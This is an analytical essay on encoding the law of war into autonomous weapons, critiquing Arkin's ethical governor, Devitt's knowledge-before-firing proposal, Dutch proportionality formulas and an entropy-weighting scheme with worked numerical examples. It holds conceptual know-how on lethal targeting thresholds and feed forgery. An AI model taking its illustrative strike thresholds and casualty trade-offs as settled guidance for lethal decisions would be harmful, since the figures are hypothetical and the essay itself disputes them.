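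Prohibitions need a low probability threshold. If the software reports a hospital only when it is at least 95% certain, a building with a 60% chance of being a hospital produces no report, and the prohibition on damaging hospitals does not apply. For anything the law protects, even a 5% chance should be enough to block the attack. Arkin's design allows a separate threshold for each kind of thing, so planners could arrange this. But they would have to remember that raising the threshold makes an attack less likely when the category is "tank" and more likely when it is "hospital".

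Missing information causes a similar problem. A prohibition applies only when the governor has the information that triggers it, so a clinic that is not on any map is not protected. The governor blocks an attack when it lacks evidence that an obligation applies, but a lack of evidence for a prohibition allows the attack to proceed.

#### What a Bayesian layer would change

Arkin's team did not specify how the governor should combine evidence from different sources, but expected the method to be probabilistic. A Bayesian model could do this. It would calculate a single posterior probability that the target is lawful, so a strike could not go ahead just because four doubtful facts each passed a separate test. It would give two intelligence reports less weight if they came from the same informant. It could also assign every unmapped building a probability of being a clinic, based on how common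 clinics are in similar towns, and the prohibition on attacking clinics would apply whenever that probability exceeded a low threshold. The prohibitions would remain hard constraints.

The Bayesian layer would still fail if its prior was out of date, if its designers had left out a hypothesis, or if the enemy forged the evidence. It also would not correct a rule that misstated the law. If someone translating the ROE for the software wrote "armed man" where the lawyers meant "enemy fighter", the model might correctly put the probability that a farmer is carrying a rifle at 0.999, and the weapon would attack him.

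### Two alternatives to the governor

Nyagudi Musandu proposed a stricter rule in 2014, under which lethal action cannot begin until every condition is verified. If one condition is that no clinic is near the target, a person or system must establish that there is none, and a map that shows no clinic is not enough. This directly addresses the governor's problem of missing information. But a weapon in a town might almost never be able to fire, since it is hard to prove that a whole street contains no clinic. People would also have to decide how much evidence counts as verification, so Musandu's rule needs thresholds too, unless it requires knowledge before firing, as Devitt proposes.

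The Ethical Control project at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, puts the limits into the mission plan. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues take the plans and constraints that the US military already uses to direct people and express them in a command language for autonomous vehicles. They want the plans to stay readable to humans because they think no one can be responsible for the result otherwise.

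The project's approach divides a mission into a fixed set of phases, with fixed rules for moving between them. A search phase might lead to an identification phase if the vessel finds a boat, and to a return phase if it does not. Because the number of phases is limited, operators can test every route through the mission before the vessel leaves. An officer can probably follow such a plan more easily than a long list of constraints that might interact in unexpected ways. But the tests cover only what the vessel does after it classifies a boat as hostile, not how often such a boat would actually belong to a fisherman.

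### Objections to the governor

#### Legal language cannot be reduced to rules

Whether a precaution is "feasible" or a civilian is taking a "direct part" in hostilities depends on circumstances that nobody can fully list beforehand, so critics doubt that programmers can translate such terms into rules. Arkin told the Italian foundation Fondazione Bassetti that he chose to work on military robots instead of babysitting robots because the law of war is clear about what is acceptable. He thinks the hard part is interpreting the situation. He also told Robohub that the logic does not have to be deep, because the rules are often so explicit.

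The cemetery scenario undermines Arkin's claim that the law is clear. Article 53 of Additional Protocol I protects historic monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of the cultural or spiritual heritage of peoples. An ordinary cemetery might not qualify, and the article does not ban attacks on fighters who happen to be near a protected site. The prototype does ban such attacks, so whoever wrote that constraint had to interpret the law and chose a stricter rule than the treaty contains.

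Yet this also suggests a better reply than Arkin's. If a weapon's orders prohibit more than the law does, as with a blanket ban on attacking hospitals, programmers do not have to settle exactly what the law permits. For example, if lawyers cannot agree on when a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, the orders can forbid the weapon to attack anyone out of uniform. The weapon will then not attack some lawful targets, and commanders may decide it is no longer worth sending.

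Proportionality is harder to handle this way. The prototype rates the military importance of a target from 1 to 5 and the expected civilian harm as none, low, medium or high. At level 1 it permits no civilian harm, and at level 5 it permits any level of harm, even high. These values are hypothetical, but the law forbids excessive harm however important the target is. A broader prohibition on any expected civilian harm would certainly satisfy the rule, but it would confine the weapon to places with almost no civilians. Anything less strict requires somebody to judge in advance how many civilian deaths a target would justify.

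#### Rules can conflict

In the cemetery, the drone's orders required an attack that a prohibition ruled out. The governor resolves every such conflict in favour of the prohibition. Prohibitions on attacking cannot conflict with one another, because holding fire satisfies all of them. This is an advantage over a general-purpose robot, which might face two rules it could not obey together.

People may still die if the robot holds fire. The convoy might be on its way to shell a village, and the governor has no rule for weighing the villagers' lives against a prohibition. Arkin would let two people override the governor, but they would need a working radio link and enough time. Soldiers also often have to balance their own safety against that of civilians. A robot would avoid this conflict if, as Arkin and colleagues argue, it has no need to claim self-defence and should put civilian lives above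 its own existence. But they would still let it defend soldiers under attack, and it would then have to balance those soldiers' safety against that of civilians.

The governor also evaluates attacks one at a time, so it cannot carry out the duty in Article 57(3) to choose the objective that endangers civilians less. If it receives only a proposal to attack a bridge beside a market, it cannot compare that bridge with another five kilometres upstream. Some other part of the software, or a person, would have to make that comparison.

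#### The governor inherits errors of perception

If the governor had been installed in the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, it would have received a report that an anti-radiation missile was approaching. It would have permitted the attack, because an obligation to stop such missiles would have applied and no prohibition would have protected a missile. Arkin's team describes the governor as a forced second opinion. It does check the proposed attack against the rules, but it can check the facts only to a limited extent because it mostly relies on the same perception data as the software that proposed the attack.

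Supporters can reply that soldiers misidentify people too, and that a machine has no need to protect itself, so it can wait until an identification is more certain. But waiting helps only if the machine's confidence falls when its identifications are less reliable. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, image models became overconfident when cloud obscured the scene. A λ with the same flaw would exceed τ when the weapon ought to wait. Independent evidence from another kind of sensor would help more than additional rules.

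### What has followed

In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, the security writer Schneier (2008) quotes Arkin describing his 2007 proposals as very preliminary. The US Army Research Office had given Arkin a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He spent the first year surveying soldiers, roboticists and policy makers, the second designing the system and the third building the prototype. Arkin called the project "a hard sell", and the magazine reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use his system. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) later argued in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that robots that look after children and old people need moral limits, as weapons do.

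In 2024 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started a programme called ASIMOV to develop benchmarks for the ethics of autonomous military systems. The benchmarks are meant to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to operate in it. The programme is not intended to build weapons or the software that controls them.

Testing of this kind could find faults like those in Arkin's prototype. Testers could run the convoy scenario hundreds of times, changing one fact each time, and record when the weapon fires. They might remove the hospital from the map, lower the certainty that the vehicles are military, or have the taxi drive away after two minutes. Some runs have an obvious right answer, since the weapon should not damage a hospital just because a map omits it. But lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether destroying a minor convoy justifies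 killing a taxi driver, and a benchmark's designers would be taking a side if they scored only one answer as correct.

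## Devitt's proposal to require knowledge before firing

In Arkin's design, the governor treats a target's identification as fact once the weapon's certainty reaches the threshold. The philosopher S. Kate Devitt asks what would justify a weapon in doing this. She proposes in a chapter that a weapon may act on probabilities when little is at stake but should have knowledge before it fires. She offers this as a framework for designing and reviewing autonomous weapons, and does not argue for or against them. The University of Queensland's *Dr Kate Devitt* page lists her as chief scientist of Trusted Autonomous Systems, an Australian defence research centre.

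### Graded belief and reliable belief

On the traditional definition, a soldier knows that a man is a civilian if he believes it, the belief is true and he has good grounds for it. Devitt describes a soldier who sees the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières helping a man and concludes that the man is a civilian. He is, but the charity also helps fighters, so the soldier's belief is true but lacks good grounds and is not knowledge.

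Bayesian epistemology measures degrees of belief, called credences, from 0 to 1. Seeing the charity's doctors might raise the soldier's credence that the man is a civilian from 0.60 to 0.65. Devitt likes this approach partly because it comes with a theory of decision, which can guide an agent who is still in doubt. The traditional definition of knowledge is little help to a soldier with a credence of 0.65, because it settles only whether a belief counts as knowledge.

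Reliabilists judge a belief by the process that produced it. People can trust a thermometer because it is usually right, even though it cannot give reasons for its reading. Devitt thinks this standard suits neural networks, because testers can measure how often the outputs are right even when the builders cannot explain a particular output, as is often the case.

But a high success rate can mean very little. Vandenburgh points out in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely diagnoses it will nearly always be right, even if its answers have little to do with who is ill. On a road where 5% of vehicles are military, software that labelled every vehicle civilian would be right 95% of the time.

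### Sosa's archer

Devitt also draws on the philosopher Ernest Sosa's version of virtue epistemology, which asks whether a belief is true because of the believer's competence. In *Knowing full well*, Sosa (2008) judges an archer's shot in three ways. It is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it hits *because* of that skill. Suppose one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back into the bullseye. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit the target thanks to the wind rather than the archer's skill.

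Animal knowledge, in Sosa's terms, is a belief that is true through competence, and it requires no reflection. Devitt's example is a fighter pilot who has learned through long training how to evade detection but cannot put the method into words. Reflective knowledge adds an understanding of where a belief came from and how it fits with everything else the person knows. Someone with reflective knowledge that two combatants are in an abandoned building could cite earlier surveillance of the building, footprints that match the enemy's boots, and steam coming from a window.

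An archer in a competition has to shoot when her turn comes, but a hunter can let an animal go and so must also judge which shots are worth the risk. Sosa imagines a hunter who has been drinking and shoots in stormy weather. His aim is still just good enough, and the wind happens to drop. The shot is apt because skill produced the hit, but taking it was reckless. A drone can also decline to fire, so skill in choosing its shots matters at least as much as skill in identifying vehicles.

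Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can know anything. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), which discusses science done by AI, explains that Linda Zagzebski's account of knowledge requires a desire to be in contact with reality. On that account, a machine without the desire would know nothing, however reliable it was. Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge, which non-human animals can have, from reflective knowledge. *Computing Machinery and Knowledge* (2020) accepts that machines can have the first kind but not the second. Devitt avoids much of the dispute by treating a system as believing a claim when it acts as though the claim were true. That is enough for reviewing a weapon, because a family in a lorry is safe if the drone declines the shots it would get wrong, even if it has no desire for contact with reality.

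### Three imagined systems

One of the three autonomous systems Devitt compares acts only when it knows, so it has to be highly competent and can work only in a narrow domain. Her example is the Phalanx gun. She thinks only man-made offensive weapons could meet its criteria, but this overlooks friendly jets, which could also meet them. The gun also depends on its crew to judge whether the criteria suit the location, so the crew holds most of the relevant knowledge.

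Devitt also imagines a system that acts on rational degrees of belief, a self-driving supply vehicle that predicts how other objects will move and keeps revising its route. It cannot know that nobody will step into the road, but an authority might certify it for a place where harmful collisions are very unlikely. Soldiers also act on less than knowledge, and Devitt notes that militaries accept some errors if the soldiers did their best to follow the law. She asks whether a weapon could operate on the same terms, but expects people to demand far more of it.

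Devitt's preferred system combines the two approaches. A drone uses degrees of belief to navigate and to classify what its camera sees, and it continues its mission while uncertain. Before using lethal force, it switches to the standard of reflective knowledge, checking its own beliefs at several levels "with appropriate human input and control". Devitt offers the Tomahawk cruise missile as a demonstration because it compares the ground below with stored maps and corrects its course. But people choose the Tomahawk's target, and the missile's checks cover only its navigation, not whether it has enough knowledge to use lethal force.

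The division between low-risk and high-risk tasks is also less clear than it looks, because the decision to fire depends on both navigation and classification. A drone that is 95% sure it is inside the permitted area can safely keep flying, but it should be much surer before it shoots. If the drone failed to collect the necessary evidence earlier, switching to a stricter standard just before firing will not supply it.

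### Why one error matters more in a machine

Devitt predicts that people will require an autonomous weapon to be many times more competent than a soldier in the same conditions, because hundreds or thousands of copies could repeat the same error. She does not say how many times more competent.

Copying software does not by itself increase the average number of errors, but it makes them occur together. Suppose each of 1,000 gunners has a 1% chance of wrongly believing that every green lorry belongs to the army. On average, ten would. If 1,000 drones share software with a 1% chance of the same fault, the average is also ten, but there is a 99% chance that no drone has the fault and a 1% chance that they all do. A higher standard makes sense if a thousand simultaneous errors are worse than the same number spread over many years, or if nobody could stop the drones in time. But finding the fault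 in one drone reveals it in all of them, and a single correction can fix them all.

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood argues that critics are wrong to assess only the weapon's reliability and leave out the people involved. If a commander sends the drones only where there are no civilian lorries, the fault may do no harm. But a fault that nobody has noticed is hard to plan around, so there is still a case for a higher standard.

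### A true belief held by luck

In Devitt's example, a soldier in a tank is aiming at a building that she may lawfully attack. To stop her from firing, an adversary has secretly replaced her data feed with a false one that shows civilians in front of the building. By chance, civilians really are walking past. Her belief that civilians are there is true, and it is justified because the feed has been reliable in the past. Yet she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. Philosophers call examples like this Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, whose 1963 paper used them to show that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

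A high posterior would not reveal the problem. Suppose a genuine feed shows civilians 95% of the time when they are present and 5% of the time when they are absent. Before looking, the soldier thinks civilians are as likely to be present as absent. If the feed then shows civilians, the posterior probability that they are present is 0.95. A model that received the false feed would also give 0.95, although a feed that always shows civilians is no evidence and should leave the probability at 0.5.

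The model could include forgery as a separate hypothesis. A 1% chance that the feed is forged would lower the posterior only to 0.94, while a 20% chance would lower it to 0.80. The posterior can therefore account for luck if the designers thought of forgery and somebody can estimate how common it is. But the posterior still cannot show whether this particular feed is forged. Vandenburgh gives an example in which a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an image from a Covid patient. No measurement of the image can distinguish the copy from the original.

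Devitt considers a remedy from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that knowledge has to track the facts. By this test, a soldier knows that civilians are present only if she would believe it if they were present and would not believe it if they were absent. The forged feed fails the test because what it shows is equally likely whether or not civilians are there. In Bayesian terms, its likelihood ratio is 1, but the model still uses the genuine feed's ratio of 19.

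In Devitt's example, luck leads the soldier to hold fire, and a strike rule should allow holding fire without any proof. A forged feed that always shows an empty street is more dangerous. If the street happens to be empty, the strike hurts nobody and the prediction is recorded as correct. The feed would still show an empty street the next day, even if the street were full of people. A reviewer who looked only at outcomes would have gained false confidence from the first strike.

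### What a reviewer could measure

A weapon has only its evidence to go on, so it cannot check whether its belief is true before it fires. Requiring knowledge before firing therefore amounts to requiring strong enough evidence. If reflective knowledge added nothing else, requiring it would only raise the evidence threshold for firing.

Skill in choosing shots does help prevent wrongful strikes, and testers could measure how much. Suppose a drone gives each of 1,000 test vehicles a probability of at least 0.99 of being military, with 900 of them in clear air and 100 in fog. It is wrong about 4 of those in clear air and 20 of those in fog. Raising the probability threshold for firing may not help, since the drone may be just as confident in fog. Suppose designers then add a separate visibility check that blocks 95 of the shots in fog and, unnecessarily, 45 of those in clear air. Wrongful strikes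 fall from 24 to about 5, and the drone gives up about 121 correct strikes.

A reviewer can use these figures without deciding whether the drone understands anything. But the check needs its own threshold, because someone has to decide how much fog is too much. It also covers only the conditions its designers thought of, so a visibility check would not help when farmers drive surplus army lorries on a clear day.

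Reviewers could also test whether the drone relies on the right features. Vandenburgh requires a belief to be safe, meaning it could not easily have been wrong. He describes a Covid detector that relied partly on the space above patients' shoulders, which happened to differ between the two collections of X-rays used to train it. The detector did worse when researchers paired images of healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients. Testers could show a drone civilian lorries in military surroundings and check whether its answer depends on the lorry or the surroundings. A model could fail this test even if it did very well on ordinary test images.

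The weapon's own explanation would be weaker evidence. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes AI systems that act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly. Vandenburgh constructs a simple model that uses an irrelevant feature and still gets every answer right, so a reviewer would be wrong to reject it for a bad explanation.

Devitt suggests that a future weapon might achieve reflective knowledge through layers of Bayesian models, in which general theories guide the interpretation of particular evidence. For instance, an upper layer might learn that decoys are common in a valley, and a lower layer would then give less weight to a tank-like shape. This could make the posterior more accurate, but it would still be a probability. If the upper layer was wrong about the valley, it would distort the estimate for every vehicle there.

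### Tested competence, legal review and later work

Devitt relies on competence tests and legal review for the decision to field a weapon. She distinguishes knowing *that* something is true, such as that hospitals are protected, from knowing *how* to do something, such as track an incoming missile. She argues that legal reviewers need to assess what the weapon knows how to do by putting it through many simulated situations and checking its actions against ethical requirements. Whether it passes an Article 36 review then depends on human confidence that it is reliable and competent in its expected use. Her framework gives reviewers better things to measure but leaves them to set the passing standard. Devitt asks how competent the combined system would have to be before any authority released it into combat, but she does not answer.

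Her later work is more doubtful about what machines can check for themselves. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, describes a sensor that is 95% confident it sees an enemy truck when there are only cardboard cut-outs of wheels. She adds that a creative adversary could trick a Bayesian system by planting false data in several sources at once. A drone with reflective knowledge would have to recognise when a system is untrustworthy, and she notes that some researchers compare this task to a problem that may have no workable solution.

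In the same chapter, Devitt proposes that people do much of the reflection before the mission. Commanders, lawyers and technical experts would work through possible situations in simulation, slowing down decisions that the weapon would make too fast for anyone to follow. They would record what it may do in an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents patients use to set out their wishes for future treatment. This would provide human input without a person having to approve each shot, but people would be reflecting on kinds of situation rather than the particular lorry in front of the drone. Devitt acknowledges that medical directives have often failed to improve outcomes, because patients' conditions change quickly and few plans cover every possibility.

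If a person had to approve each shot instead, the weapon would no longer be autonomous in the usual sense, and the approval might add little. In *Bad, mad, and cooked*, Devitt (2022) warns that operators may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures in a system they barely control. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre found no evidence so far that software which labels objects on a soldier's screen reduces errors or improves ethical decisions.

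Even genuine reflective knowledge would not make an attack lawful or right. *The Routledge Handbook of Virtue Epistemology* describes an assassin who chooses and aims her shots well but still commits murder. Devitt begins her original chapter with a story from the former soldier Paul Scharre, whose sniper team in Afghanistan saw a little girl herding goats. She circled the soldiers and radioed their position to the Taliban. They did not target her, although a weapon programmed to kill might legally have done so. Such a weapon could know exactly what the girl was doing and fire for that reason. It would spare her only if people had written orders requiring it to.

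## Two models that weigh civilian harm against military advantage

Even a weapon that identified its target with certainty would have to hold fire if the attack would harm too many civilians. Arkin's prototype applied this rule by matching five levels of military importance to four levels of harm. Two later models use finer-grained numbers. A Dutch model divides expected harm by expected military advantage and compares the result with a limit. An Australian model scores military need and proportionality and adds the scores. Both are research proposals, but the military already has a cruder number, a preset figure for civilian deaths.

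### From possible outcomes to scores

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a 2022 workshop paper, starts from the steps that American and NATO commanders follow when they plan an attack. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers wrote it to show that a program could carry out the legal checks in that process. They did not claim that anyone could yet build the sensors or make the predictions it would need.

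Their system first lists the available decisions, each of which combines a target, a weapon and a way of delivering it. It then predicts the possible results of each decision and their probabilities, and scores every result for military advantage and for civilian harm. To get a decision's expected advantage and expected harm, the system multiplies each score by the probability of that result and adds up the products.

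Suppose a bomb has an 80% chance of bringing down a bridge, which scores 60 for advantage, and a 20% chance of only cracking it, which scores 10. The expected advantage is 50. If the bomb also has a 30% chance of killing ten people in nearby houses, and each death scores 1 for harm, the expected harm is 3.

The system then discards any option that violates weapons treaties, falls short of the commander's minimum goals or fails any of three tests taken from the law on attacks. It ranks the remaining options by military advantage. Neural networks may supply the predictions and scores, even if nobody can fully explain their outputs, but the legal tests are written rules that a reviewer can read. This is a strength because anyone can check the rules with a few numbers. Such a check shows that several of the rules are wrong.

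### The legal tests as formulas

In what follows, A is the expected advantage of an attack and H is its expected harm.

#### Choosing between targets

Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who can choose between objectives offering a similar advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least. In the workshop paper, the formula for two targets is:

If A₁ ≈ A₂ and H₁ < H₂, select target 1; otherwise select target 2.

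This works when the advantages are similar. When they differ, the "otherwise" case applies and the formula selects target 2, however much harm that involves. For example, if target 1 is an ammunition depot with an advantage of 50 and a harm of 2, and target 2 is a checkpoint with an advantage of 20 and a harm of 9, the formula selects the checkpoint, which has a lower advantage and a higher harm. If someone swaps the numbering, it selects the depot. Article 57(3) does not cover targets with different advantages, so the test should not select either of them.

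*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023), a later journal article by the same three researchers, drops the "otherwise". An attack passes unless another attack offers an equal advantage and a better result for civilians. But the formula requires the advantages to be exactly equal, while the treaty uses the word "similar". Calculated scores will hardly ever match exactly, so an attack with an advantage of 50 and a harm of 9 would pass even if another offered an advantage of 50.1 and a harm of 2. Treating scores within two points of each other as similar would solve this, but somebody would have to justify that margin.

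#### The limit on harm

The proportionality test in the workshop paper is a simple ratio. An attack is legal if

H / A ≤ limit

With a limit of 0.1, the attack on the bridge passes, because 3/50 is 0.06. If the expected harm were 6, the ratio would be 0.12 and the attack would fail. Neither version proposes a value for the limit, so the papers don't define how much harm is excessive. Because the test uses only the ratio, doubling every advantage score has the same effect as doubling the limit. The formula also sets no maximum on harm, so at the same limit, a target with an advantage of 1,000 would justify a harm of 100.

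In the journal article, a score for the well-being of civilians, which falls as harm rises, replaces H. If W is that score, an attack passes when

A ≤ limit × W

The printed formula is backwards. Suppose W is 0.2 and the limit is 100. An attack with an advantage of 10 passes, but one with an advantage of 50 and the same effect on civilians fails. A weapon that followed this formula would therefore be allowed to do the most civilian harm when the military advantage was smallest. The correct test would multiply A by W and require the product to reach a minimum. The article's own formula for minimising harm does multiply them, so the printed test looks like a slip.

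#### Minimising harm

Attackers must also choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm as far as feasible. Both versions of the framework turn this duty into a search for the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. (The workshop formula selects nothing if two options tie for the lowest ratio, which the journal version corrects.)

Suppose a large bomb would give an advantage of 100 with a harm of 10, and a smaller one an advantage of 50 with a harm of 6. The ratios of harm to advantage are 0.10 and 0.12, so the formula selects the large bomb, although it does more harm. Kwik and colleagues reason that commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. That is reasonable if the smaller bomb would not achieve the commander's goal. But if an advantage of 50 is enough, the large bomb adds four units of harm for an advantage the commander doesn't need. It would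 be better to discard the options that fall short of the commander's goal and then pick the least harmful of the rest.

The order of the tests matters too. In Zurek and colleagues' version, the tests can run in parallel and an attack has to pass them all. If the options also include a tiny warhead with an advantage of 5 and no expected harm, its ratio is zero, so it alone passes the minimisation test. But if the commander's goal is an advantage of at least 40, the warhead fails that test, and no option passes both. Zurek and colleagues conclude that no attack could then satisfy both the goals and the law. That does not follow, because the small bomb might satisfy both. The mistake is on the safe side, but commanders who saw the system refuse plainly lawful attacks would be tempted to switch the test off.

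### Who supplies the scores

*Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?*, a short 2022 conference paper on the same model, presents what its abstract calls an experimental verification. However, Zurek and colleagues call the scoring the key technical and moral challenge and the most controversial part of their approach.

They suggest that people could write a formula for each score, or that annotators could score many imagined results and a model could learn to imitate them. Some scores are easy, because any commander would rather cause five civilian deaths than ten. It is harder to say whether killing a health worker is worse than killing a farmer, or whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with guests in it. If the enemy's high command were meeting in that hotel, two reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to attack,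 and the law would accept either reasonable judgement.

Training a model on annotators' scores may hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose half the annotators score the military advantage of attacking the hotel at 20 and the other half score it at 80. The model will learn a score of about 50, which none of them chose. If the harm is 10 and the limit on the ratio of harm to advantage is 0.25, the first group's ratio is 0.5, which is over the limit, and the second group's is 0.125, which is under it. The model's ratio is 0.2, so the weapon attacks. A designer could keep the spread of the scores along with the average and refer cases where the scores differ widely to a person.

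The framework also assumes that the target has been correctly identified. The journal version adds a filter that removes attacks on unlawful targets, but assumes that the filter works. Any Bayesian model of whether a lorry belongs to the army would have to be part of that filter, before harm is weighed against advantage. If designers instead counted the chance of hitting the wrong lorry as one more expected harm, a large advantage would again lower the strike threshold.

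### One certain death or a 1% chance of a hundred

One strike will certainly kill one civilian. Another has a 1% chance of killing a hundred and will otherwise kill nobody. Both have an expected toll of one death, so if every death gets the same score, the workshop formulas treat them alike. Other ways of summarising the same two strikes give very different answers:

| Measure | One certain death | 1% chance of 100 deaths |
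|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Most likely number of deaths | 1 | 0 |
| Worst possible number of deaths | 1 | 100 |
| Expected deaths, leaving out results with a probability of 1% or less | 1 | 0 |
| Average well-being score, if the score is 1 / (1 + deaths) | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The last two rows matter for the journal version, in which Zurek and colleagues count only results with a probability above a cut-off, which represents a "reasonable chance" of their happening. With a cut-off of 1%, the hundred deaths are excluded and the second strike counts as harmless. More detailed predictions make this worse. Suppose a strike has a 10% chance of killing civilians, and the software divides this into 20 possible death tolls with a 0.5% chance each. Each falls below the cut-off, so the calculation ignores the entire 10% chance.

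The article also describes the well-being score as inversely proportional to harm. It gives no exact formula, but 1 / (1 + deaths) behaves in roughly this way. A strike that kills no one scores 1, one death lowers the score to a half, and the hundredth death makes almost no difference. A weapon that ranked strikes by their average score would rank the second strike far higher. A designer could choose the curve for mathematical convenience and, without noticing, decide how much weight the weapon gives to a small risk of a massacre.

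A good argument for using expected deaths is that a thousand strikes of either kind would kill about a thousand people on average, so a commander who refused only the second kind would save no lives in the long run. After 100 strikes of the second kind, the chance of at least one massacre would be 63%. A weapon that strictly followed a rule based only on the worst case would almost never fire, because almost any bomb could in theory go astray and hit a crowded building.

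Even so, people have reasons to treat the two strikes differently. A hundred deaths at once could wipe out most of a village. The 1% estimate is also much harder to check than the certain death. If the true figure is 3%, the expected toll is three, and testers would need hundreds of comparable strikes to detect the error. The treaty covers harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause, but it does not require attackers to take an average.

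One solution is to cap the expected deaths from a strike and also forbid any strike with more than, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 50 or more people. The second limit would rule out the strike that risks a hundred lives, while the strike with one certain death would still have to pass the ordinary proportionality test. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024), a later paper from the group behind the framework, discusses how to combine the uncertainty of attacks with the scoring of harm and advantage.

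### Weights taken from variation

In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, partly funded by the US Defense Department, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) address a different problem. An army might test a weapon in far more simulated situations than a commander could judge one by one. In their scheme, people design the ethical measures before the simulation and choose from a few options after it. During the simulation, the computer has to combine the measures by itself, so it needs a weight for each. They assume that acceptable ways to measure things like proportionality already exist.

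Akay and colleagues weight each measure by how much it varies, reasoning that a measure that hardly changes cannot help anyone choose between options. They apply this even to deaths, so casualties that stay high in all scenarios get less weight. This makes some sense for ranking options, because if every option kills fifty people, the deaths do not help identify the best one. But those fifty deaths matter a great deal to whether anyone should attack at all. Including "do not attack" among the options would make the number of deaths vary again.

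#### How the example works

In the paper's example, an autonomous weapon faces a column of enemy armoured vehicles that is slowly approaching a patrol. The weapon works with two measures. Force protection stands for military advantage, and a higher proportionality score means that the weapon is more likely to have permission to fire. The researchers compare two scenarios, one in which protecting the troops is prominent and a more ethically complex one in which the weapon is less likely to engage:

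| Simulated scores | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average for force protection | 15 | 8 |
| Average for proportionality | 4 | 10 |
| Variance of force protection | 7 | 2.5 |
| Variance of proportionality | 1 | 4 |

The first method calculates how each measure's variance divides between the scenarios. The shares are 74% and 26% for force protection, and 20% and 80% for proportionality. The method then calculates the entropy of each pair of shares, which is highest when the shares are equal. The entropies are 0.576 for force protection and 0.500 for proportionality, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.54 and 0.46. The weighted averages are about 9.9 for Scenario 1 and 8.9 for Scenario 2, so the method ranks Scenario 1 as the better place to use the weapon.

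This formula contradicts the researchers' stated aim. They write that a measure should not get a high weight if its variance is similar for every option, but that is when entropy, and therefore the weight, is highest. In the example, the variance of proportionality differs more between the scenarios, yet proportionality gets the lower weight. If the method instead used the gap between each entropy and its maximum, as their aim suggests, proportionality would get a weight of 0.62 and Scenario 2 would come first.

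In the second method, an expert states beforehand how each measure should divide between the scenarios. A measure gets more weight the further the simulation departs from the expert's figures. The third method compares each measure's entropy with that of the others.

| Method | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Scenario ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1 |
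| Distance from the expert's figures | 0.07 | 0.93 | 2 |
| Comparison with the other measure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Scenario 2 comes first whenever proportionality has more than about 54% of the weight. Akay and colleagues conclude from the change in ranking that human judgement is important. They are right, but their second method is an odd way to include it. The expert had divided proportionality 10% to 90%, and the simulation gave 20% to 80%. If the expert had predicted the simulation exactly, the distance between the two would have been zero and proportionality would have had no weight. The expert also cannot say that civilian lives matter more than force protection, because the figures for each measure must separately add up to 100%. The researchers answer that the range of the scores should already reflect each measure's importance. If so, it is hard to see why the weights should then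 multiply one measure by 13 times as much as the other.

With only two measures, the third method gives each half the weight regardless of the simulation results, because its formula produces the same number for both, the sum of the entropies minus one.

#### What the accuracy figures do

In the example, the weapon's target detection has a precision of 85%, meaning that 85 of every 100 objects it labels as targets really are targets, and a recall of 75%, meaning that it finds 75 of every 100 targets. For non-targets, the precision is 95% and the recall is 92%. The weapon's overall accuracy must be at least 88%.

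None of these figures enters the calculation, so the weights and the ranking would be the same if the precision were 50%. The paper assumes that the weapon can recognise and track targets and can supply reliable scores. But with a precision of 85%, 15 of every 100 supposed targets are something else. On a road where only 5% of vehicles were military, a detector with the same recall figures would be wrong about roughly two-thirds of the vehicles it identified as targets. The figures are also inconsistent if they describe one classifier tested on one set of vehicles. The two recall figures and the target precision would then imply a non-target precision of about 86%, and an overall accuracy of about 86%, which is below the required minimum. The figures may describe separate detectors, but the paper does not explain how the weapon would combine them.

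The test used only 1,200 random numbers, 300 for each measure in each scenario, drawn from a distribution that stood in for a simulation. The example therefore shows how the arithmetic works but provides no evidence about how a weapon would behave. The scale of the scores is also unclear, because the paper defines them as lying between 0 and 1 but reports averages from 4 to 15.

Adding the measures together is a bigger problem than any of the weights. Proportionality already compares harm with military advantage, so adding force protection to it counts the advantage twice. Proportionality is also supposed to be a limit, but in Scenario 1 a high score for force protection makes up for a low score for proportionality. The Dutch framework avoids this by rejecting any attack that fails the proportionality test. Akay and colleagues suggest that an autonomous weapon could also derive the weights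 itself, in simulations it runs before deciding whether to fire. No commander would then choose from the options.

### A preset number of deaths

The US military has used a much simpler tool, the non-combatant casualty value. The term refers both to the number of civilian deaths that planners expect from a strike and to the cut-off that determines who has to approve it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, explains that a strike above the cut-off needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president. The reported cut-offs were 30 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and 35 for strikes in Afghan towns in 2008. Drinkall took both figures from a 2014 study by Gregory McNeal, who pieced them together from leaks and testimony.

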